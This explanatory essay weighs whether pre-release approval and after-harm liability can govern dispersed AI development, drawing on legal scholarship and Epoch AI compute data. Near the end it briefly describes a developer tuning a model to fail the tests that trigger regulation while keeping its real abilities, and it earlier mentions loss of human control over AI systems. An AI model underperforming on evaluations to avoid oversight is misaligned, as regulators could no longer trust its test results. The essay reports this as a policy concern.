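# Whether approval before release and enforcement after harm can govern dispersed AI development

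## The two kinds of control and the argument that dispersal defeats both

Governments have two main ways of controlling a risky product. They can examine it before it goes on sale and refuse permission if it fails, or they can allow sales without prior approval and make someone pay or stop if something goes wrong. Lawyers call these ex ante ("before the fact") and ex post ("after the fact") control. Since at least 2010, some legal scholars have argued that neither works for artificial intelligence (AI), because many people in many places can build it and because a system may keep changing after inspection.

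Ex-ante approval forbids the release of a system until an authority has examined it and given permission. In the United States, for example, a new drug goes through discovery, preclinical research, clinical research and review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and safety monitoring continues after it reaches patients. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an essay on how far the US Constitution would allow a similar scheme for AI, treats approval as permission to develop and produce as well as to sell. Its scheme would require AI developers to make the case for a model's safety before they start to build it.

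Ex-post enforcement covers the fines, lawsuits, orders and prosecutions that follow a harm or a breach of the rules. After a car accident, the police may prosecute the driver, and the injured person may sue the driver, or the manufacturer if the brakes failed. No official approved the journey in advance. The law relies on drivers and manufacturers taking care because they know they could be prosecuted or sued.

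Most countries apply both kinds of control to the same product: drugs need approval before sale, and patients can sue the companies that make them. Scholars disagree about which to rely on more for AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends the common law, the general rules that judges have built up case by case, and argues that statutes written for one new technology entrench established firms and suppress experiment. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, also wants more attention to what happens after harm, but because Tran thinks nobody can predict enough of what AI systems will do for prevention to suffice. Tran also thinks existing liability law is poorly equipped to deal with the harms that prevention misses.

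Both approaches work tolerably well for medicines and cars because four conditions usually hold.

| Condition | Approval of a medicine | Liability for a car accident |
|---|---|---|
| A known maker | A company applies, and the authority can turn it down | Number plates and brand names lead to the driver and the manufacturer |
| A stable product | The tablet in the pharmacy has the same composition as the tablet in the trial | Engineers can inspect the wreck for the fault that caused the crash |
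| A foreseeable harm | Trial staff know roughly which side effects to look for | A careful driver or designer could have seen the danger |
| A solvent defendant | The company has sales and assets to lose if it cheats | The driver, the manufacturer or an insurer can pay |

Approval and liability depend on these conditions to different degrees. Approval can work even when the applicant has little money, because the authority's main power is to refuse, but it fails as soon as people can release the product without applying. Liability doesn't require an application, but it fails when the person at fault has too few assets to pay for the damage. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof, and the threat of a court judgment gives them little reason to take care.

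### How people make AI models

Whether the conditions hold for AI depends on how people make it. Developers build a modern AI model as a network of simple processing units, then run a program that adjusts the strength of the connections between the units, example after example, until the outputs improve. This process is called training, and the numbers that record the connection strengths are the model's weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, the heaviest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Fine-tuning is further training of an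 existing model, for instance on radiological images, and costs a small fraction of what the original training did.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how openly developers should release advanced models, explains that the weights capture what the model has learned. Anyone who downloads them can therefore run the model, build on it or fine-tune it for another purpose, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Other companies keep the weights on machines they control and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can still alter the model or cut a customer off.

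### McGinnis and the garage

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, made an early version of the dispersal argument in reply to a proposed ban. Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, had called on the world to give up technologies that could lead to machines with general human abilities. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) answered that no government could enforce such a ban. He argued that a nuclear bomb requires substantial infrastructure and relatively few technologies, whereas AI has many possible routes, institutions no richer than colleges were already pursuing it, and the research "can be done in a garage". He thought a treaty on AI had no prospect because international inspectors could not reliably verify promises even about nuclear weapons. He also thought a state would struggle to enforce a ban on its own residents.

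He twice limited this claim to current levels of technology. He concluded that the United States should fund research into AI that would not harm people, with expert panels choosing the projects, rather than prohibit or heavily regulate the field.

### Scherer on approval

Six years later, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the attorney Matthew Scherer extended the argument from bans to the ordinary tools of approval and liability. His examples came from the AI of the time: chess engines, driverless cars and share-trading programs. He compared these systems with the "public risks" of the twentieth century, Peter Huber's term for dangers that come from central or mass production, spread widely, and are largely beyond the understanding and control of the people exposed to them.

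Nuclear technology, mass-produced consumer goods, industrial pollution and large quantities of toxic substances all required expensive facilities, equipment and labour, which usually only governments and large corporations could afford. The workers had to be where the machinery was, and anyone could see it. Regulators therefore had little trouble establishing what Scherer calls the "who" and "where" of a risk. He identifies four features of AI research and development that remove this advantage.

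Discreetness means AI development needs little visible infrastructure. Anyone with a reasonably modern computer and an internet connection can contribute, from a garage, a dormitory room or the lobby of a train station, and an authority cannot examine developers it does not suspect exist. Scherer thinks McGinnis's comparison with colleges overstates the resources required, and he regards discreetness as the most jarring difference between AI and older risks.

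Diffuseness means that the people working on even one component may be far apart and belong to no common organisation. Dispersed development is work by many people or firms, often in different countries, with nobody in charge of them all. Scherer's example is scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning tools that outsiders can modify through the website GitHub. By 18 April 2015 users had made more than 18,000 modifications. On 2 April nine users made nineteen, and their profiles listed locations in Switzerland, France, the United States and India, or no location. The example is somewhat weaker than it may seem, because it shows strangers maintaining a toolkit together rather than building a dangerous system, and because all nineteen changes passed through a single company's servers.

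Discreteness means that different people can design the components of an AI system in different places and at different times without conscious coordination. Developers save money by using free libraries and commercial off-the-shelf software, and a library's author often cannot know who will use it later. An authority could approve every component and still know little about the combined system.

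Opacity is the possibility that a system's inner workings stay secret and resist reverse engineering. A car has about 30,000 parts, but designers, suppliers and mechanics all understand how they interact. Much of an AI system's code may be proprietary, and both the firms that build on the system and the consumers who use it may miss a design defect. Opacity therefore makes approval harder even when the developer is well known and has filed an application.

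Together, these features mean that an authority must deal with participants in several countries who may have no contract with one another. Rules that bind only one country's citizens may have little effect on the project. Large firms are easier to find, but Scherer expected that they could move AI work offshore if the rules at home became too intrusive, because the work needed little space and only cheap infrastructure.

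### Scherer on enforcement

Enforcement after harm does not require anyone to have found the developer beforehand. But it has its own problems, which Scherer attributes to the autonomy of AI systems, meaning their ability to act without a person directing or even watching them.

He starts with foreseeability. Courts commonly hold people liable only for harm they could reasonably have foreseen, and AI systems can produce results that nobody expected. C-Path, a program that learned to assess breast cancer samples, found that the supportive tissue around a tumour was a better guide to the patient's prospects than the cancerous cells, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. Developers want such surprises because they are a large part of what makes the systems useful. So a designer may intend a system to act unpredictably without foreseeing the particular act that injures someone.

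Causation is even harder to establish when a system learns, because its behaviour then depends partly on its experience after release, which no designer can control or predict. A court could treat that experience as a superseding cause, an intervening event significant enough to release the original wrongdoer from liability. The victim might then have nobody to sue. Scherer moves rather quickly between this case and that of C-Path. A chess engine can surprise its programmer without having changed since its release, but a self-modifying system, one whose behaviour or code changes through its own operation, may no longer be the system the designer sold.

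Local control is lost when the people legally responsible for a system can no longer direct it, and general control is lost when no human can. The cause may be a malfunction, a security breach, the speed of a computer, or a goal that the programmers specified badly. Scherer notes that in the "flash crash" of 2010, interacting trading algorithms did enormous economic damage very quickly. Share trades can at least be reversed in theory, but when harm is irreversible, a lawsuit afterwards can only compensate survivors and warn others. Scherer also considers whether a sophisticated system might improve its own hardware and programming until its abilities far exceeded those of its makers. He concludes that if such systems prove to be more than theoretical, action in advance would be necessary.

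The features that hamper approval also hamper compensation, because they multiply the possible defendants. Someone may have designed a component years before the AI project that used it was conceived. A court may hesitate to find that this designer could have foreseen the harm, and it may be equally reluctant to blame an end user who could not see how the system worked. Even if several parties bear some fault, the court has to divide liability among them. Solvency plays little part in this analysis, but dispersal makes it a problem too, because a contributor in a dormitory room will seldom have the money to pay for a serious accident.

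### How much of the argument survives

Scherer still considers regulation possible. He observes that courts have always adjusted their rules on causation as technology changed, and that they long ago learned to apportion liability among the makers of car components. He argues that legislation could reduce opacity by requiring firms to publish the code of systems they sell, or by giving more transparent firms lighter liability. The control problem is serious once a system is running, but in his view it does not make development harder to regulate beforehand. He therefore proposes voluntary certification, with limited liability for certified systems and strict liability for the rest.

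Scherer admits that the two remaining problems, discreetness and diffuseness, look more stubborn. He argues that although people can develop AI in secret and in scattered groups, the important work will not necessarily happen that way. Google had paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in January 2014, and other large technology companies had major AI projects. Economies of scale and access to money and staff favoured such firms. Their advantage would be greater if computing power proved crucial. Scherer cites an estimate that the human brain performs 10^18 operations a second, which on his figures is about thirty times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of 2015 and some twenty million times that of a typical laptop of 2012. If strong AI needed anything like this, national governments and large corporations might be the only bodies able to build it for many years, and regulators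 would be dealing with the kind of highly visible organisations they are used to.

The comparison with the brain was speculative, but computing power did become crucial. Judging by the costs and chip counts in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developing a leading model is far beyond what someone could do in a dormitory room. But the report also describes techniques that could help disperse development. Developers have learned to spread training across separate data centres. They can also use distillation, which trains a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such examples. Because distillation needs a teacher, it cannot by itself produce a model better than the best existing one, so it helps followers more than leaders. Scherer's qualification therefore fits the leading companies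 much better than those behind them.

Concentration is also a problem for McGinnis's remedy, publicly funded safety research. Scherer points out that such research is unlikely to have much effect alone when private firms spend so heavily, and that something would still have to induce the firms to adopt its results.

The legal scholar John Danaher examined the argument before Scherer's article appeared in print, in a post published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He divides it into eight problems, which he does not find equally convincing: the definition of AI, foreseeability, local control, global control, and the four features of research and development.

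Danaher is not very worried about the difficulty of defining AI. Scherer had found no satisfactory definition and used an openly circular one, machines that do what would require intelligence in a human. Danaher replies that "energy", "medicine" and "transport" are also vague terms, yet all three are regulated, and that legislators can use a broad term and leave regulators to decide what deserves scrutiny. He also suspects that the foreseeability problem is "not particularly serious". Courts already apply strict liability, which requires no fault, and vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for the acts of another, and legislators or courts could extend both to AI. This is a good answer to who should pay, but it does less for a victim who cannot identify the developer or whose developer is bankrupt.

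Danaher largely agrees with Scherer about control. He likes the distinction between local and global loss of control because it does not depend on superhuman intelligence. Quite limited systems could do serious harm outside anyone's control. He thinks all four features of research and development are serious problems, and that diffuseness and opacity are probably the worst. Diffuseness seems to require global coordination, and the history of climate change and nuclear proliferation gave him little hope of that. Opacity may get worse as regulators start using AI in their own decisions. On Scherer's point about large corporations, he accepts that they are easier to regulate but adds that they have considerable lobbying power.

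In a second post for the IEET, Danaher argued that two of the obstacles Scherer identified also count against Scherer's own solution. Certification requires the agency to find someone to certify, but a scattered network of developers may not want to sell a product and so may have no use for the benefits of certification. And if AI systems can act in ways their designers did not anticipate, the agency's staff will have difficulty judging whether a system is safe. Danaher still thought the scheme would probably be better than nothing.

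### Three claims in one argument

The argument is hard to judge largely because it combines three claims: there are many developers, the systems change, and no single state has jurisdiction. Any one of these could be true while the other two were false. Danaher's "diffuseness", for example, covers both a scattered team and a team that straddles legal borders, though a team scattered across one country would raise no question of jurisdiction.

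The number of developers depends on who counts as one. Many people can edit a software library, fewer can fine-tune a capable model, and very few can pay for a leading one. Large numbers of developers weaken approval because some never apply, and they weaken liability because some can't be traced or can't pay. This would be true even if every developer lived in the same country and no product changed after its release.

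By contrast, the problem of systems changing after approval can arise with only one developer. Suppose that a single well-known company sold a system that kept learning from its users. The authority would know whom to summon, but it could not be sure that its certificate still described the system six months later. A system may modify itself, its maker may update it, or an outsider may fine-tune a copy. Only fine-tuning by outsiders has much to do with dispersal, and open weights make it far easier.

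Jurisdiction becomes a problem as soon as two countries are involved. Scherer thought that a state or provincial legislature could reach only a small fraction of AI research, and that national legislatures had the same weakness compared with a treaty. He considered a comprehensive treaty a remote prospect, citing the failures of the Doha trade talks and the Copenhagen climate conference. Tran gives two cases in which the problem doesn't depend on the number of developers, and everyone knows who made the model. In the first, an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI, an American company, for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but a court would have had to decide which country's courts could hear it and which country's law applied. The second case is hypothetical. A company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on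 an American firm's open model, such as Meta's Llama. If the chatbot gives out false health information, local law can reach the local company, but the American firm's responsibility is unsettled.

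## How dispersed AI development is

The number of people a regulator would have to deal with depends on which stage of AI development the law covers. A handful of companies make the chips, for example, while a large and uncounted number of people build products on finished models.

### Chips

Nearly all of the best AI chips pass through one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, covers three components that limit how many chips the industry can make. TSMC makes the advanced logic wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits for calculation. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies those circuits with data. TSMC then joins logic and memory in a single package.

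Four American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) bought nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and they still buy roughly 80–85% of the advanced packaging. They used only about 11% of the most advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, because makers of phones and personal computers also buy those. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains that the data don't cover the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon, so they are a poor guide to how many chips China can make for itself.

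TrendForce, a market research firm, put TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking sales at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026. That figure includes chips for phones and many other products. TSMC's share is larger for the most advanced manufacturing processes, which AI chips use.

### Who owns the computing power and who uses it

Ownership of AI computing power became more concentrated between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the share owned by five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) rose from 63% to 71% over that period. It compares different chips by converting them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, based on how many operations each can perform per second. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the total, or around five million H100-equivalents,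 and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%.

The Chinese figure is probably too low because it leaves out smuggled chips, which one estimate put at over 100,000 in 2024, and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap. In mid-2025, Epoch AI attributed 15% of the computing power in a dataset of AI supercomputers to China and 75% to the United States. That estimate counts listed supercomputers, while the newer one counts chips sold to companies, so they do not show that China's share fell by two-thirds.

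Developers can also use chips they don't own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they train on and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
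|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, but what share of the world's total this is depends on how quickly buyers install their chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the working total at about 16 million if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six, so the five developers had between 38% and 51%. The article, published before the newer estimates, concluded that they probably had less than half.

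That leaves a lot of computing power outside the five developers. Some of it runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social networks, and some serves smaller model developers or runs open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. If so, the chips outside the five developers could in principle support hundreds of such runs. Most of those chips are busy with other work, but the hardware needed to train another GPT-4, a model from 2023, is no longer scarce, and a company without a data centre can rent it.

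AI computing power may become more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five years. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and it would require the two companies to keep outbidding everyone else.

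### Developers of the largest models

The European Union's AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify models that may pose "systemic risk". Legal duties apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models above the threshold, and no newer count is as thorough. Going by the names on the list, twelve developers made them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19. The other developers were xAI, Meta, Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu (now Z.ai), ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Seven of the twelve are American and three are Chinese.

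The count is approximate. It includes only publicly disclosed models and doesn't count fine-tuned versions separately. Many developers no longer publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often has to infer it from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also listed 22 more models that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out. The true number in mid-2025 could therefore have been noticeably higher than 33, or somewhat lower.

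The number is certainly higher now. Bertuzzi, a journalist who covers AI regulation, reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, puts the number at between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A higher threshold only delays the growth. The first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

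But more models need not mean many more developers. Twelve developers had already produced 33 models, and the same companies will pass a fixed threshold repeatedly as their budgets grow. If models need approval before release, many applications from a dozen known companies are mainly a staffing problem for the authority. They don't create Scherer's problem of developers the authority has never heard of.

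The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and these summaries also allow a rough count of models further down the scale. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin found 39 summaries in August 2026 and thought that about 20 more models should have had one. This total of roughly 60 excludes models for which enforcement starts in 2027, and one company may be responsible for several.

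### Developers a few months behind

Most of the policy argument about dispersal concerns models slightly behind the best, because many of them have open weights. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one. The average was three months in an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch AI measured the lag using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score so far. It then found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that open model. The number of days between the two dates was that day's lag, and the published figure is the average of these lags.

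The estimated lag depends heavily on what counts as "not significantly better." Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from the test results and recalculated the index each time. Epoch AI treated an open model as having caught up if the model beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations, which is a lenient standard. If the open model had to have the higher score on the best estimate, the average lag would be six months.

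The gap in ability between open-weight and leading models on a given day averaged 8 ECI points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI gives two reasons why its figures may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more for the public ones. Leading companies also do not always release their best models, so the comparison may leave out the most capable one.

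Other measurements give lags of three to seven months. The blogger yaroslavvb used a different index in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) and found that GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put the same model four to seven months behind on computer hacking tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in October 2026.

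It is hard to say whether open models are catching up, because the measures disagree. On AISI's tests, the gap narrowed from the six to ten months measured for earlier open models, but on Epoch AI's general measure it widened slightly. Even a short lag can leave a large difference in capability when the leading models are improving quickly. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

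A count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP leaves out many of these models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model from April 2026, used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 148 on the ECI in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier, with roughly eleven times as much training compute. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, but even if the compute figure is far off, Kimi K2.5 used much less compute. Better training methods account for part of such reductions.

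Still, few developers work at this level. The highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch AI's 2026 data come mainly from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all large or well-funded Chinese companies. An American or European regulator can easily identify them but has difficulty establishing jurisdiction over them.

There may be four or five makers, but once one of them publishes its model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can hold a copy. That hardware is getting easier to obtain. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

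### Distillation

Followers can also learn from the leaders' products through distillation, which means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs. The student's developer sends the teacher a large number of questions and stores the answers, ideally with the reasoning steps, then trains the student to give similar answers. A developer that has the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the probability that the teacher assigns to each possible next word. These probabilities are more informative than the answer alone because they show which other words were likely.

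Distillation is cheap because the teacher's developer has already done the trial and error. A student can imitate a good solution to a mathematical problem without having to find it. But the student must already be fairly capable to learn from the examples, and it learns most about the subjects the questions cover. It can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without becoming as good as the teacher at unfamiliar problems.

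Distillation matters for dispersal because a company that keeps its weights secret can still lose some of its lead if customers use the answers it sells them as training data. The company can ban this in its terms of service and close suspicious accounts, but customers who distill its model may look much like ordinary heavy users.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the followers' progress comes from distillation. If most of it does, the followers depend on the leaders, and rules that slowed the leaders or restricted access to their models would slow everyone. If the followers rely mainly on their own research, the same rules would let them catch up. Anyone who argues that strict approval at home would just give the market to foreign developers therefore has to assume that those developers rely mainly on their own research.

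### Fine-tuning and building agents

Nobody knows how many people fine-tune models. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where developers publish and download models, show the number of public uploads, but this is a poor measure of the number of developers. One person may upload the same model in several file formats, while a hospital that fine-tunes a model for its own use may upload nothing. Most uploaded models are also far too weak to concern a regulator.

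Even so, the number is very likely large, because anyone with a downloaded model, some examples and a little computing power rented by the hour can start without telling the original developer.

Building an agent is easier still. An agent is a program that lets a model pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code and sending messages. Its builder may not have to train anything, because a short program, a set of instructions and either a paid account with a model company or a downloaded model are enough. No register of agents exists, and the line between an agent and an ordinary application that uses AI is too vague for a precise count.

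McGinnis's garage and Scherer's dormitory room are accurate descriptions here. However, people who build agents on a closed model still depend on the company that runs it, unlike those who run downloaded weights on their own machines.

### The arithmetic of many developers

People who worry about dispersal often have a simple calculation in mind. Suppose there are n developers, and each independently has a probability q of releasing a dangerous system. The chance that any one of them does not is 1 − q, so the chance that none of them does is (1 − q)^n. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

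1 − (1 − q)^n

Small individual risks add up quickly.

| Number of developers | If q is 2% | If q is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 22% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 500 | Almost 100% | 39% |

If the formula is right, a regulator who makes almost every developer careful may still fail, because one careless developer is enough. With five hundred developers, q would have to fall to about 0.01% to reduce the total risk to 5%. But nobody has measured q, and the 2% is only illustrative.

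The formula also assumes that the developers' risks are independent, which is doubtful when they share the same materials. If five hundred people fine-tune one open model, and the danger comes from a flaw in that model, either nearly all of their versions have the flaw or nearly none do. The chance of at least one dangerous release could then be close to 2% rather than 100%. Independence is more plausible for deliberate misuse, because one person's decision to attack a hospital's computers has little to do with anyone else's.

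It is also unclear what n should count. A developer that releases several models takes several chances, so a few busy companies can create the risk that the formula attributes to a crowd. With a 2% risk for each model, twelve developers that had made 33 models between them would have a 49% chance of at least one dangerous release, not 22%. (Releases from the same company are unlikely to be independent either.)

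The assumption of equal capability is a bigger problem, because a student with a laptop can't release the same system as OpenAI. Suppose a certain kind of harm requires a model that only twelve of five hundred developers can build. The other 488, who are working on weaker models, add nothing to the risk of that harm, so the answer is 22%. But all five hundred count for a harm that any fine-tuned model can cause, such as a convincing fraudulent email.

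These tiers are temporary. If followers are four to seven months behind, a capability that twelve developers have in January may be available to several more by the summer. If one of them publishes the weights, hundreds of other developers can have it the same day. Differences in capability therefore give a regulator time, but this helps only if someone uses it to find the danger and prepare for it.

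Fine-tuning and agents are too dispersed to control, but chips, large data centres and, so far, the training of the most capable models are not. Developers a few months behind the leaders are an intermediate case, because they are few enough to name but mostly work in China. If a Western government cannot influence them before they publish their weights, it will have to deal with everyone who downloads the model afterwards.

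## Approving AI systems before release

Only a dozen or so companies train the largest models, so an authority could summon them all. It would then have to judge their evidence. Drug regulators, the usual model for approval before release, have advantages in judging evidence that an AI regulator would lack.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as the power both to make a firm test its product and to decide from the results whether the firm may go on to the next stage. Many rules include only the power to require testing. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report certain test results to the government, but no official could refuse permission to proceed because of them.

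The regulator's veto makes firms take the tests seriously. A drug company would usually be content to launch on weaker evidence than the regulator wants, but because it needs approval, it runs more trials and runs them the way the regulator prefers. New drugs also earn more than old ones, partly because of patents, so even a rich company needs future approvals and has reason to keep the regulator's trust. The same should be true of a company that releases several AI models a year, but it isn't true of someone who publishes one modified model and never plans to seek approval again.

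### Defining the product

A drug regulator approves a molecule, so reports on thousands of patients are all evidence about that molecule. An AI regulator could approve the weights, the weights together with their safety filters, or the finished product with all its tools and instructions. Fine-tuning can change what a model will do, and so can scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a long task. If a hundred companies each alter an approved model differently, the regulator may learn little about the other versions from an accident involving one of them.

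Carpenter and Ezell also point out that the company deploying a model often didn't train it. A firm that builds a medical chatbot decides which safeguards to add, but it may have neither the money for thorough tests nor access to details of how the developer made the model. Licensing only the original developer would leave those decisions unreviewed, while licensing every deployer would require regulators to oversee the large and uncounted group that approval was supposed to avoid.

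Somebody also has to decide which models are dangerous enough to need approval. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford analysis of four common proposals for AI law by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, discusses a bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham that would have licensed "dominant" platforms, defined by their users and sales. Such a rule would have missed OpenAI, which was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT. A compute threshold works better, but as training methods improve, more of the models that need approval will fall below it.

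The timing is awkward too. A drug that fails its trials sits on a shelf, and hardly anyone would steal it in order to use it. A model that fails is still a file that a thief could copy. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need permission earlier, before a large training run or before they operate a large data centre. (Developers also use models internally before release, which approval at release does nothing about.)

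### Setting the tests

In drug trials, researchers look for familiar injuries such as liver damage, which many drugs cause. They have long known how to measure it and what it leads to. The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for a harder situation, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be harder still, because nobody can list all the possible events. They compare red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

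Regulators can set a standard more easily when they know how people will use the product. Guha and colleagues observe that safety agencies design crash tests to imitate common accidents. But a general-purpose model is not tied to a particular use when its developer finishes it, and researchers may still be finding out what it does well long after release.

Even when everyone agrees on the harm, a clean set of results proves less than it might seem to. Suppose that each use of a product carries an independent chance p of some serious harm, and that n tests produce no case of it. The probability of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest risk that the tests have not made implausible:

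p ≈ 3/n

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, a risk doctors might accept in a treatment for a deadly disease. A model that passed all 10,000 of its tests could still fail once in about 3,300 uses. If customers used it ten million times a day, it could fail about 3,000 times daily.

More tests would lower the figure, and testing a model costs far less than recruiting patients. However, the formula also depends on the tests resembling real use. Doctors can try to recruit trial patients who resemble the people who will later take the drug. But someone who wants to misuse a model looks for a request the testers didn't think of, and once they find it they can repeat or publish it.

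Test scores can also be misleadingly high, because developers train models on enormous amounts of web text that may include the test questions. Guha and colleagues worry about misleadingly low scores too, since a developer that wanted to avoid oversight could adjust a model to fail the tests that trigger regulation without reducing its real abilities.

### Gathering the evidence

A drug company can't easily hide a clinical trial. It has to register the drug before testing it on people, outside scientists and statisticians help design the trial, and the trial takes place in hospitals and clinics with their own professional rules. Selling an unapproved drug on any scale is also hard, partly because insurers generally pay only for products on their lists. Carpenter and Ezell stress that these institutions developed alongside the drug regulator and do much of its work.

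AI developers mostly test their models on their own computers, decide what to record, and have commercial reasons not to share it. Nothing like bank supervision exists for them, though banking shows that an industry can operate under close supervision. According to Carpenter and Ezell, American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022, and regulators receive hundreds or even thousands of indicators from each institution every quarter.

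Guha and colleagues suggest adopting a practice from medicine by requiring developers to register each test before running it, along with the data and the measure of success, and then report the result. This would make it harder to run ten tests and publish only the best one. It would work quite well for a dozen companies with compliance departments. The regulator would still need a way to find developers who test models without registering, though companies that rent out computers may notice the largest training runs.

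### Deciding

The regulator then has to approve or reject the system, and its speed matters more for AI than for drugs. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA took a median of 2.8 years to review new drugs between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, although some researchers attribute part of the decrease to weaker evidence.

If an American authority held a leading model back for ten months, and open-weight developers stayed about four months behind, a downloadable equivalent might appear before the review was half finished. The delay could do more harm than good if it only changed who released the capability first. However, it would also slow any developers that rely on distilling the leading model.

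Faster review needs expert staff, whom governments struggle to hire and keep. The FDA does have some experience, having approved more than 500 medical devices that use AI by October 2022, the first in 1995. Most do one defined job, such as reading a scan, so the agency can check how often they get it right. Even so, developers update their systems often, and regulators have to decide when an update is large enough to need a new application.

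A regulator should also consider how much harm a refusal would prevent. Guha and colleagues examined an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which chatbots had told students with no scientific training how someone might start a pandemic. They found substantially similar information on Wikipedia and argued that controls on laboratories and raw materials might do more good than licensing chatbots. That judgement concerned 2023 models, and for each new generation of models a regulator would have to compare again what people could do with and without them. A drug regulator can make this kind of comparison more easily, because trials can give some patients the drug and others a placebo.

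### Watching the market

The FDA continues to monitor drugs after approving them. Doctors report side effects, and the agency can change the label, order further studies or take the drug off the market. It does some of this rather badly. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that after five years companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further research.

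A mistaken approval can be easier to correct for AI than for drugs. A company that runs a model on its own machines can change or withdraw it within hours, whereas a drug company has to recall boxes from pharmacies. But a regulator that approved an open-weight model by mistake could do very little about it.

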